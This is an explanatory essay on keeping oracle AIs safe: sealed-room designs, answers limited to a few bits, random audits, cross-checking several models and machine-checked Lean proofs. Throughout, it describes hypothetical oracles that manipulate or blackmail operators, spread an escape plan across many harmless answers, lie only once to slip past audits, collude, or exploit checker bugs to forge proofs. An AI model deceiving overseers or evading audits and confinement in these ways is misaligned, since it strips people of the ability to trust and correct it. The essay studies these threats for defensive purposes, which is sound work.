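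According to the theorem, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1. This result depends on the assumption that accurate but harmful theories need more memory. In support, Cohen and colleagues note that successful programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is suggestive, but those tasks are very different from the case that matters.

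The word "eventually" also matters, because the theorem doesn't cover the early sessions. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. Nobody can build BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues hope that the sealed room and the short horizon will carry over to systems people can build.

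### Misleading the person in the room

Inside the room, BoMAI has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator. Its reward depends on whether the operator finds an answer convincing, and correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. The thumbs-up signal that helped make ChatGPT flatter its users created a similar incentive, but BoMAI would be much more capable and would have only one person to study.

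In an online discussion of the design, a critic suggested asking BoMAI whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards, so BoMAI would get more reward by saying no. Another critic argued that BoMAI will never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to earn full reward.

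Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator but do not consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and try again. If a convincing solution turns out to be faulty, a team that now understands the problem better goes in to hear a new proposal. In the next session, they ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. If BoMAI convinces them it will, they become even better at judging later proposals.

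They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. So they think BoMAI could hardly make such a threat credible.

The reply about deception is reasonable where mistakes show up quickly and do limited harm, as when a useless cancer drug fails in the laboratory. It is harder to defend for a drug that works but damages the liver ten years later. BoMAI would not have planned the damage, but it would have had no incentive to avoid it and would have had an incentive to leave it out of a persuasive report.

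Critics in the discussion also worried that an operator might leave with a harmful idea persuasive enough to spread. A defender of the design replied that extreme outcomes are unlikely unless something is aiming for them. The defender also suggested dividing the room so that a second person could watch the operator for signs of manipulation and end the session. These points make an accidental catastrophe less likely but don't ensure that the answers are correct.

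How much that matters depends on the question. The same defender proposed asking BoMAI how to build a safe AI without these restrictions, and then asking in the next session why that design would fail. BoMAI would also be trying to convince the operators with its second answer, so they would need another session to check it, and so on. If they stopped too early and built a faulty design, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

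## Limiting an answer to a few bits: the low-bandwidth oracle

BoMAI can write at any length, so its operator may read a persuasive argument. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can't argue, because it must pick its answer from a fixed list, L, of answers that people judged acceptable before they asked the question. In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no".

Armstrong and O'Rourke again assume that some message would persuade people to release the oracle, and that the oracle knows what it is. If that message isn't on the list, the oracle can't send it. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's reward, the list therefore gives some protection for a single question even if training has left the oracle with the wrong goals. People also get to read every answer.

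People can check every entry on the list, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. Nobody knows how to make that estimate for a superintelligence. In the persuasion trials, an AI limited to about 55 words per reply still changed people's minds, so a safe limit is probably much shorter.

### Counting an answer in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two options. Choosing from a list of |L| answers takes log₂|L| bits, so two answers take one bit and 32 answers take five. Each extra bit doubles the number of answers the oracle can choose from.

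When people combine answers, their bits add up, so the number of possibilities multiplies. Two picks from a list of 32 select among 32 × 32 = 1,024 possibilities, and twenty yes-or-no answers select among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Five bits are enough to pick a letter of the alphabet, with a few codes left over for punctuation, so twenty yes-or-no answers could spell a four-letter word. About 8,000 could spell a message of nearly 300 words.

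The bits in an oracle's answer are easy to undercount. *The Advice Complexity of a Class of Hard Online Problems* (2014) points out that "at most 1 bit" allows three options, because an adviser can send a 0, a 1 or nothing. Twenty such replies have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations. Timing can carry information too. If the oracle can reply in any minute of an hour, its choice of minute adds almost six bits, so operators should deliver every reply after the same delay.

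### When safe answers combine

Checking each of an oracle's answers separately isn't enough if people will act on several, because answers that are safe individually may be dangerous together. Similarly, every medicine on a list of 32 may be safe by itself, but the list contains 496 pairs, and some of those may be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the low-bandwidth oracle, like the counterfactual one, to care only about its reward for the current question, because otherwise it could give a series of harmless answers that together led to its release. Commenters on a contest Armstrong ran doubted that developers could ensure this. An oracle that cares about one question and one that cares about its whole future may give identical answers during training, so rewarding those answers wouldn't favor one over the other.

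Splitting a long answer among several oracles can bring back the risk that short answers were meant to avoid. If people trust five-bit answers but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. This is safe if they can check the first five bits and settle the reward before running the second oracle. For example, if a 1,024-metre pipeline has a leak, one oracle can name a 32-metre section. Engineers test the pressure there, and then another oracle names the exact metre. Only one section leaks, so an oracle that wants its reward can't use its answer to send any other message.

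If two oracles each give half the combination to a safe with 1,024 possible combinations, nobody can test either half alone. Both oracles would have to wait for their rewards until people had read both halves. Each could therefore supply half of a dangerous message instead, expecting a higher reward once the whole message had got them released.

### Questions that the answer changes

Because people read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, its forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, such as which of 32 asteroids will pass closest to Earth. They also allow questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent still scores best when people hear it. If R is the reward, o the oracle's actual output, o′ a possible answer and ∅ a blank one, the condition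 is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where "argmax" means the answer with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the oracle must name which of three shares will rise most this week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of shares and r is the named share's final rank. The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the worst. In the invented figures below, naming a share attracts buyers and adds 5 percentage points to its rise in a calm market or 8 in an excitable one.

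| Share | Rise if not named | Rise if named, calm market | Rise if named, excitable market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| B | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| C | 3% | 8% | 11% |

In the calm market, naming B lifts it to 9%, still below A's 10%. Only naming A earns the full reward, so the question meets the condition. In the excitable market, naming B would lift it to 12% and naming C would lift it to 11%, so either would beat A if named. Whichever share the oracle names will come first, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer A.

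Rewarding the oracle for the size of the rise instead would fix this example, because naming A would bring the highest reward. But if C were a tiny company whose price jumped by 20 points when named, naming C would bring the highest reward. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the reward as well as the question.

Even a short list of allowed answers can include one that causes harm when people act on it. The question "Will this bank fail within a week?" allows only one bit, but a "yes" could start a run on the bank. People checking the list have to consider what readers would do after each answer, as well as whether the words look harmless.

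For questions that fail the condition, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values instead of a single one. It proves that there is always a set that exactly covers people's reactions to it and to every narrower answer inside it. In the earlier bank run example, a range from 10% to 90% would stay correct if readers treated it like some figure within the range, but it would give them very little information.

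### Judging an answer with no obvious truth

If people ask an oracle which research project on a list to fund, they can't look up the right answer afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project along with another drawn at random from the list. After a set period, people compare the two and reward the oracle according to how much better its project did. Their judgment can be entirely subjective, provided the oracle can predict it.

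In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong applied this method to a million AI safety projects that would be judged a year later. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits, the same amount of information as twenty yes-or-no answers.

The random project gives the judges something to compare with. Its average quality hardly depends on which project the oracle names, so the oracle still does best by naming the strongest. Because both projects receive money, the recommended one can't win just by being funded. The size of the lead also matters, because a reward for winning alone would hardly distinguish the best project from the second best. On a list of 32, the best would always beat a random rival, and the second best would do so 97% of the time.

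The method also avoids asking for forecasts about projects that nobody will try. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains that ordinary scoring fails when people always follow the advice and see only the chosen option's outcome, as with the forecaster who lied about drug A. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to reward an expert in that position for both a recommendation and a forecast. The low-bandwidth oracle makes only a recommendation and gets a higher reward when the project does better, so it gains nothing by recommending a project that will predictably fail.

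But the reward depends on what the judges think, so a project that impresses them might beat a more valuable one. They may also favour the recommended project if they know which it is. One contest entrant proposed having the oracle rank a million experiments. A program would pick three at random, people would carry them out without knowing their ranks, and experts would judge the results. People would see the oracle's top ten only after the judging. This hides the recommendation from the judges, but a choice of ten experiments from a million carries about 178 bits, which is not low bandwidth.

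The oracle also has to wait a full year for its reward. Another participant imagined that one of the options would stop a hostile AI from taking power. The oracle might recommend a different option, expecting the hostile AI to take over the scoring and give it the maximum score.

### How much harm one bit can do

*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) analyses a case where one false bit can be extremely costly. Suppose a skier can rent skis for £1 a day or buy them for £10, but doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. An adviser who knows the future needs only one bit to tell the skier whether to rent throughout or buy at once. If the adviser lies and the skier rents for 200 days, the skier pays £200 instead of £10, and a longer season would increase the loss.

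The skier can limit the damage by following the advice only partly. For example, the skier can buy on the fifth day if advised to buy, and on the tenth if advised to rent. The table shows the most the skier could pay, as a multiple of the lowest possible cost.

| Strategy | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice completely | 1 | No limit |
| Ignore it and buy on the tenth day | 1.9 | 1.9 |
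| Follow it partly | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that even unlimited advice can't improve on this compromise unless the skier makes some choices at random. However short the advice is, the possible loss depends on what the skier does with it. An oracle's operators can hedge in the same way by starting with a small trial of a recommended drug. They can't hedge if they ask whether it is safe to release the oracle and then act on a "yes".

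Even a choice between two options that people have checked can be dangerous. In a discussion of *how to safely use an optimizer*, a commenter imagined an oracle choosing between two respectable pieces of software, one of which people often set up insecurely. The oracle could make a leak much more likely by always recommending that one, even while giving accurate reasons. Another commenter replied that a choice this important is worth far more than one random bit. That reply is fair for a long plan in which most choices don't matter, but people who can ask only one short question will probably ask about a choice that does.

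A shorter list helps because it is less likely to contain a dangerous answer that the people checking answers approved by mistake. Suppose one in every 10,000 approved answers is dangerous. A list of 32 then has about a 0.3% chance of containing a dangerous answer, a list of 1,024 has about a 10% chance, and a list of a million would almost certainly contain some. A random choice from any of these lists would be dangerous only 0.01% of the time, but a hostile oracle would look for a dangerous answer and choose it.

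Adding "undetermined" to the list gives a hostile oracle another way to influence people. If researchers asked whether each of twenty approaches to a cancer drug can work, the oracle could reply "undetermined" for every approach it wanted them to abandon. A successful experiment might expose a false "no", but no experiment could refute "undetermined", because it makes no claim about the drug. Giving no reward for "undetermined" would push an honest oracle to guess when it didn't know, so a partial reward would be better. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "undetermined" 0.7, the oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering "undetermined" whenever it is less than 70% confident. This removes the incentive to mislead only if the reward is the oracle's only goal.

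One argument made online goes further and holds that even a yes-or-no oracle could cause a catastrophe. Any finite plan can be written as a string of ones and zeros. The oracle would answer truthfully until people trusted it, then spell out a plan that served its own goal, one bit at a time. The argument assumes that:

- the oracle pursues a goal over many questions
- it can predict what people will ask and do
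- people ask enough questions for the answers to encode the plan
- they put the answers together and act on the result without understanding it.

Critics doubted that anyone would ask an oracle questions like "Is the first bit 1?" A defender replied that someone who wanted a program for taking over the world might. An accurate oracle could supply the program this way without scheming. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules would forbid these questions because nobody can judge one bit of a program until the rest arrives, but someone seeking such a program would ignore the rules.

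### What a short list leaves out

A recipe, a program or an explanation won't fit in a few bits. A recipe of 1,000 letters would take 1,000 picks from a list of 32, and nobody could check most of the picks separately. Armstrong also acknowledged in the contest post that people couldn't have a long discussion with the oracle to clarify what they meant.

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among options that people already have. If chemists list 1,024 molecules, the oracle can name the most promising one with ten bits. That could save them about a thousand laboratory tests, but it won't give them a molecule that nobody thought of.

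Armstrong named two joint winners for this design in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. In one winning entry, people list possible weaknesses in a plan for building safe AI, and the oracle picks the one most worth investigating. They spend equal time investigating that weakness and a random alternative from the list, then reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. The people do all the reasoning themselves, but the oracle can't point out a weakness missing from their list.

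The other winner asks the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. The answer is a location and a place to look, such as a basement. About five trillion squares 10 metres across would cover the Earth, so specifying one of them takes about 42 bits, before adding the place to look. People can approve that form of answer in advance, but they can't check every square. They would also have to consider what happens if the oracle sends the police to an innocent person's home.

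*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a way to limit the oracle's choice while allowing long answers. People write a program that tests whether an answer is good enough. They also choose a random rule that only one in every m possible answers satisfies, and the oracle must find an answer that passes both tests. Suppose 10¹⁵ designs are good enough, a million of those are dangerous, and m is 10¹⁰. The chance that any dangerous design satisfies the rule is at most 0.01%, but about 100,000 good-enough designs should remain. The oracle's freedom of choice falls from about 50 bits to 17, however long each design is.

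This works only if dangerous designs are rare. The commenter who raised the software example argued that they are common, because an ordinary plan can be dangerous if it leaves something out, such as a routine security step. People also have to choose m without knowing how many good or dangerous designs exist. If the oracle returns nothing, they may be tempted to relax the rule, and a deceptive oracle could withhold answers until the rule is loose enough to let a dangerous one through.

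## Choosing checkable questions and auditing answers at random

If operators accept answers longer than a few bits, somebody has to check them, which is much easier for some questions than for others. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave practical advice on choosing questions in their 2012 paper.

Questions for an oracle AI can be divided into predictions and problems. A prediction question asks what will happen, for example how many patients in a planned trial will be alive in five years. A problem question asks how to do something, such as cure those patients. Events eventually show whether a prediction was right, although publishing it may have influenced them. A solution can work and still have a side effect that nobody asked about. People can reduce this risk by asking for predictions about the solution. After receiving a drug design, they could ask how the drug will perform in particular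 laboratory tests, then run the tests.

Armstrong and his co-authors prefer answers that are specific, understandable, reversible and independently checkable. A design for a bulldozer, one of their examples, does well on all four. Engineers know what a bulldozer is for, can read the drawings, and can leave out any part they can't explain. They can test a prototype on an empty site without the oracle's help, and scrap it if it fails. They could still miss a fault that appears only after 5,000 hours of use, but it would probably affect a limited number of machines.

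A plan for redesigning the world economy does badly on all four. People disagree about what a better economy would be, no one could follow every step of the plan, and there is no separate economy to test it on first. If it failed after ten years, nobody could give people back the jobs and savings they had lost. The cancer drug falls in between, because doctors can test it on a few patients and stop the treatment, but they can't always reverse liver damage.

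The 2012 paper also suggests publishing questions in advance and putting them to a vote. Outsiders could then point out an ambiguous or dangerous question before the oracle answers it, and an owner would find it harder to use the oracle for private gain. But publication takes time and can do harm. If people learn that a government plans to ask whether a certain bank will fail, they may withdraw their money before the oracle replies. A majority could also vote for a question whose answer would help it exploit a minority.

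### When checking is easier than answering

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap between generating and verifying. It distinguishes the computational gap from the factual gap, where recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and the aesthetic gap, where people can recognise great writing they could not produce. In mathematics, the check is even stronger when an answer comes with a proof that a machine can verify.

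An oracle is most useful where answers are much easier to check than to find, because people can then check answers they could never have found. Giving the checking to another AI has its own problems. Davidson and colleagues taught language models invented facts, then retrained them on changed versions. The models gave only the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. A checker with this flaw would approve an outdated treatment as readily as its replacement.

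### A thousand clean checks

Even easy checks add up to a lot of work when an oracle answers thousands of questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a random audit. The operators choose a random sample of answers to check only after the oracle has answered all the questions. Any answer may be checked, and if one fails, the operators reject them all.

If a share p of the answers is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen answers are all correct is

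(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.3% of answers were wrong, 1,000 random checks would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. So if 1,000 checks find none, the operators can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. As Armstrong notes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, this works however many questions people ask. A thousand checks give the same assurance whether the oracle has given a hundred thousand answers or ten million.

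But an error rate below 0.3% isn't very reassuring if one answer could cause a disaster. The table shows what we can expect an audit of 1,000 answers out of a million to find.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers in a million | Chance that the audit includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1% |

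In the last case, the operators would have to check about 259,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten.

A program can pass every test in a random sample and still have faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI agents wrote 69 versions of a program from a specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Forty-eight versions passed all of 200 random tests, but 21 of those failed at least once when run on a million random tests. The worst failed 10,469 times, or about 1% of the time, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 tests. Most of the others failed a few hundred times, so even 1,000 tests would probably have missed them.

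### Why the oracle must not know which answers people will check

Those programs failed by accident, but an oracle might lie deliberately. Armstrong warns against using special test questions, because an oracle could recognise them, answer them truthfully and lie on the rest. The operators should choose what to check only after the oracle has answered, and by a method it can't predict.

The threat of an audit may then discourage habitual lying, but it is much less effective against one carefully chosen lie. If operators check 1% of answers at random, an oracle that lies 500 times has only a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, while an oracle that lies once has a 99% chance. To deter that single lie, the loss from getting caught would have to be more than 99 times as large as the gain from succeeding. No loss is large enough if the lie would free the oracle and put it beyond punishment.

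Choosing at random isn't enough if some answers are impossible to check, because an oracle could recognise a question that no human can solve and lie without being caught. Armstrong's version of the audit therefore includes only questions that people could solve, given enough time. This makes the statistics valid, but it means the oracle mainly saves labour. If each question would take a mathematician a month, checking 1,000 answers by solving the questions again would take 83 years of work. Choosing problems whose solutions are quick to verify avoids much of this work.

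### True answers that pass the audit

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every bad answer they examine. If they recognise only half, 1,000 clean checks show that the error rate is below about 0.6%, rather than 0.3%. If they recognise one in ten, the limit rises to 3%.

Auditors who check only whether answers are true will not catch those that are true but harmful, so an audit can come back clean however many there are. For example, they would pass a correct poison recipe, a one-sided drug report or a self-fulfilling forecast.

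Operators could also audit for harm, but they would have to judge what readers will do with each answer, and some effects take years to appear. Auditors also have to read the answers, which exposes them to any manipulation in the text. They could avoid this by solving the question themselves and having a program compare their solution with the oracle's, but that is practical only for short answers such as numbers.

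### Asking several oracles

Another check from the 2012 paper is to compare the replies of several oracles that can't communicate, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The idea is that truth is the natural point of agreement. Two witnesses who saw a blue car will both say "blue" if they're honest, but may well name different colours if they lie without having spoken to each other. Armstrong adds that the oracles should be quite different from one another, and preferably have different goals and not know each other's.

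Separate oracles might still converge on a false answer. If a company asks whether its new drug is safe and every oracle is rewarded for pleasing the company, they may all answer "yes". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models often fail to clearly correct a user's false claim, even when they can identify it as false if asked to check it. The models objected less to a claim attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend. A question that contains the reader's mistake may therefore lead every model to the same wrong answer.

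Very capable oracles might also predict one another's lies, especially if the same lie would benefit them all. And honest oracles will agree on a falsehood if they all learned it from the same books and websites. Researchers can't yet measure how superintelligent oracles would coordinate, but they have measured how often today's models make the same honest mistakes.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

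Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

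If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

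A simpler method is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when the company and design differed. One pair from two companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

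Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

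n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten weaker models whose errors had a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent evidence but not always better answers. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones. The group was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

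In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying financial text, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors had been independent, only two or three would have been the same. Some of these passages may be ambiguous, in which case the models may have made a reasonable choice that the graders didn't share. There were only two passages that all 44 models in the test got wrong.

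Models' forecasts seem to be even more similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief, so some of the 0.77 probably reflects how hard the questions were.

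The evidence on whether models make the same mistakes is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although the weaker models' error patterns closely resembled one another (0.90). Operators therefore have to measure how similar the errors are for the particular models and questions they use. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that differences in company or design are a poor guide to whether two models will fail independently.

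Asking one model repeatedly is no substitute for asking different ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses results in which GPT-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers were the same, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

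### What agreement is still good for

Shared errors limit how accurate a majority vote can be. On a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Unanimous agreement can be much more reliable, depending on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave the same problems to four models from different developers. On 500 maths problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and their shared answer was right in 99.5% of those cases. On graduate-level science, unanimous answers were right 77% of the time, though this figure comes from only about 26 questions. The shared mistakes in science came from common habits, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks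 normally use. Agreement was most reliable in mathematics, where people already have other good ways to check an answer.

The missile programs show both the benefit and the limit of combining several attempts. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the expected 115 or so if their failures had been independent, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

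Many of the programs had made the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and they measured the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. Using a different company's AI or a different programming language didn't reliably prevent the error. In a 1986 experiment with the same specification, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by 27 people also failed together far more often than would be expected by chance.

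Disagreement can still show operators where to look. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those that the majority got wrong. Those correct minority answers were lost in the majority vote, but a lawyer who examined the disputed questions could have used them. Operators could also have the oracles criticise each other's answers before a person decides between them. But if operators check only disputed answers, oracles can avoid scrutiny by agreeing, so the random audit has to include unanimous answers too.

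## Answers that come with a machine-checked proof

If an oracle sends a proof with its answer, a fairly simple program can check the proof, so people don't need to trust the oracle or know how it found the answer. A proof also covers every case, while checking 1,000 random answers can show that an oracle is usually right but can't rule out a wrong answer that matters.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For example, it can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that some whole number r satisfies a = r + r. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, and uses r + s as half of their sum. Lean then confirms that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s). The proof covers every pair of even numbers, while an audit of 1,000 pairs would leave the rest unchecked.

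A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". Flattery and confident phrasing have no effect on it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this strictness makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

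The method now works for very hard problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, confirmed the proof a day later. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said no human understands it yet.

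Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker, the axioms, and the specification, which is the exact statement proved.

### Trusting the checker

Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs in its proof-checking kernel that made it possible. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean reads it, and one of these could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's developers played this down in their release notes (2026), because a hostile program running alongside the kernel already had more direct ways to subvert the check.

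The second bug was more serious because it also defeated comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Ramana Kumar had published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true and that implies every other statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

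An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to Lean's notes on the second fix, one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. Two checkers are unlikely to share a bug by accident, but a forger can look for a separate bug in each, and an oracle that wanted to deceive people would probably be very good at finding them.

The groups that checked the Riemann proof took precautions against this. They first converted the proof into an inert file, so that no program hidden in the original could run during the check. They then used several checkers written in different languages, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO reports that a separate reconstruction, on a machine with no network connection, matched all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported file. With these precautions, a bug in the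 checker is one of the smaller worries about an oracle's proof.

### Axioms and specifications

Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Most proofs in Lean need only three standard ones, but an author can add more. An oracle could add "this drug is safe" as an axiom and then prove in one line that the drug is safe. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, so this trick is easy to spot. Rute (2025), advising newcomers on a Lean forum, reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

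Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets authors postpone a step they haven't proved. Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days, using only the three standard axioms and leaving no placeholders, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

The specification is harder to check because no program can compare it with what people meant to ask. Rute warns that an AI can make a worthless proof look convincing by putting inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. Suppose a theorem begins, "Let n be a whole number greater than 5 and less than 3." No such number exists, so any conclusion about n follows, and Lean will rightly accept the proof. The comparator tool guards against this by letting people write the statement themselves and then confirming that the AI has proved exactly that statement.

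In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how many steps certain calculations need. Somebody has to compare the proof's formal files with the accompanying paper. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that, according to the proof's documentation, Lean checks the statements in those files but doesn't establish that they capture everything in the paper.

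That comparison is manageable for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line in a minute and let Lean check the proof, but "this drug is safe" has no equivalent one-line statement to check.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Suppose a host is choosing dinner guests under rules such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carla". Each rule has three parts, and at least one must hold. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list obeys all the rules. With n possible guests there are 2ⁿ lists, which is over a billion for 30 guests. The exponential time hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

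In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that an internal Claude model found with no human input, along with a Lean version of the result. The notation 2^o(n) means that for any positive c, however small, the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) as n grows. The method always gives the right answer and also counts how many guest lists obey the rules.

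But "eventually" may mean only when n is enormous. Suppose a method takes 2^(1000n/log₂ n) steps. That also counts as 2^o(n), yet trying every guest list would be faster until n passed 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a programmer can't tell from a statement of this form whether the method is useful for 30 guests or 3,000.

The result also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the more famous question of whether problems like this one have a method whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of n. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that OpenAI's method isn't that fast. The Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the number of steps than the paper does. That limit is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, but the paper's own figure has not been machine-checked.

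The proof also doesn't cover what happens when people learn the result. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, said about 50 of his published papers might become irrelevant or need another look. The results don't directly break existing encryption. If they did, the proof would be just as valid, but publishing it would be an information hazard.

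### 123 software libraries

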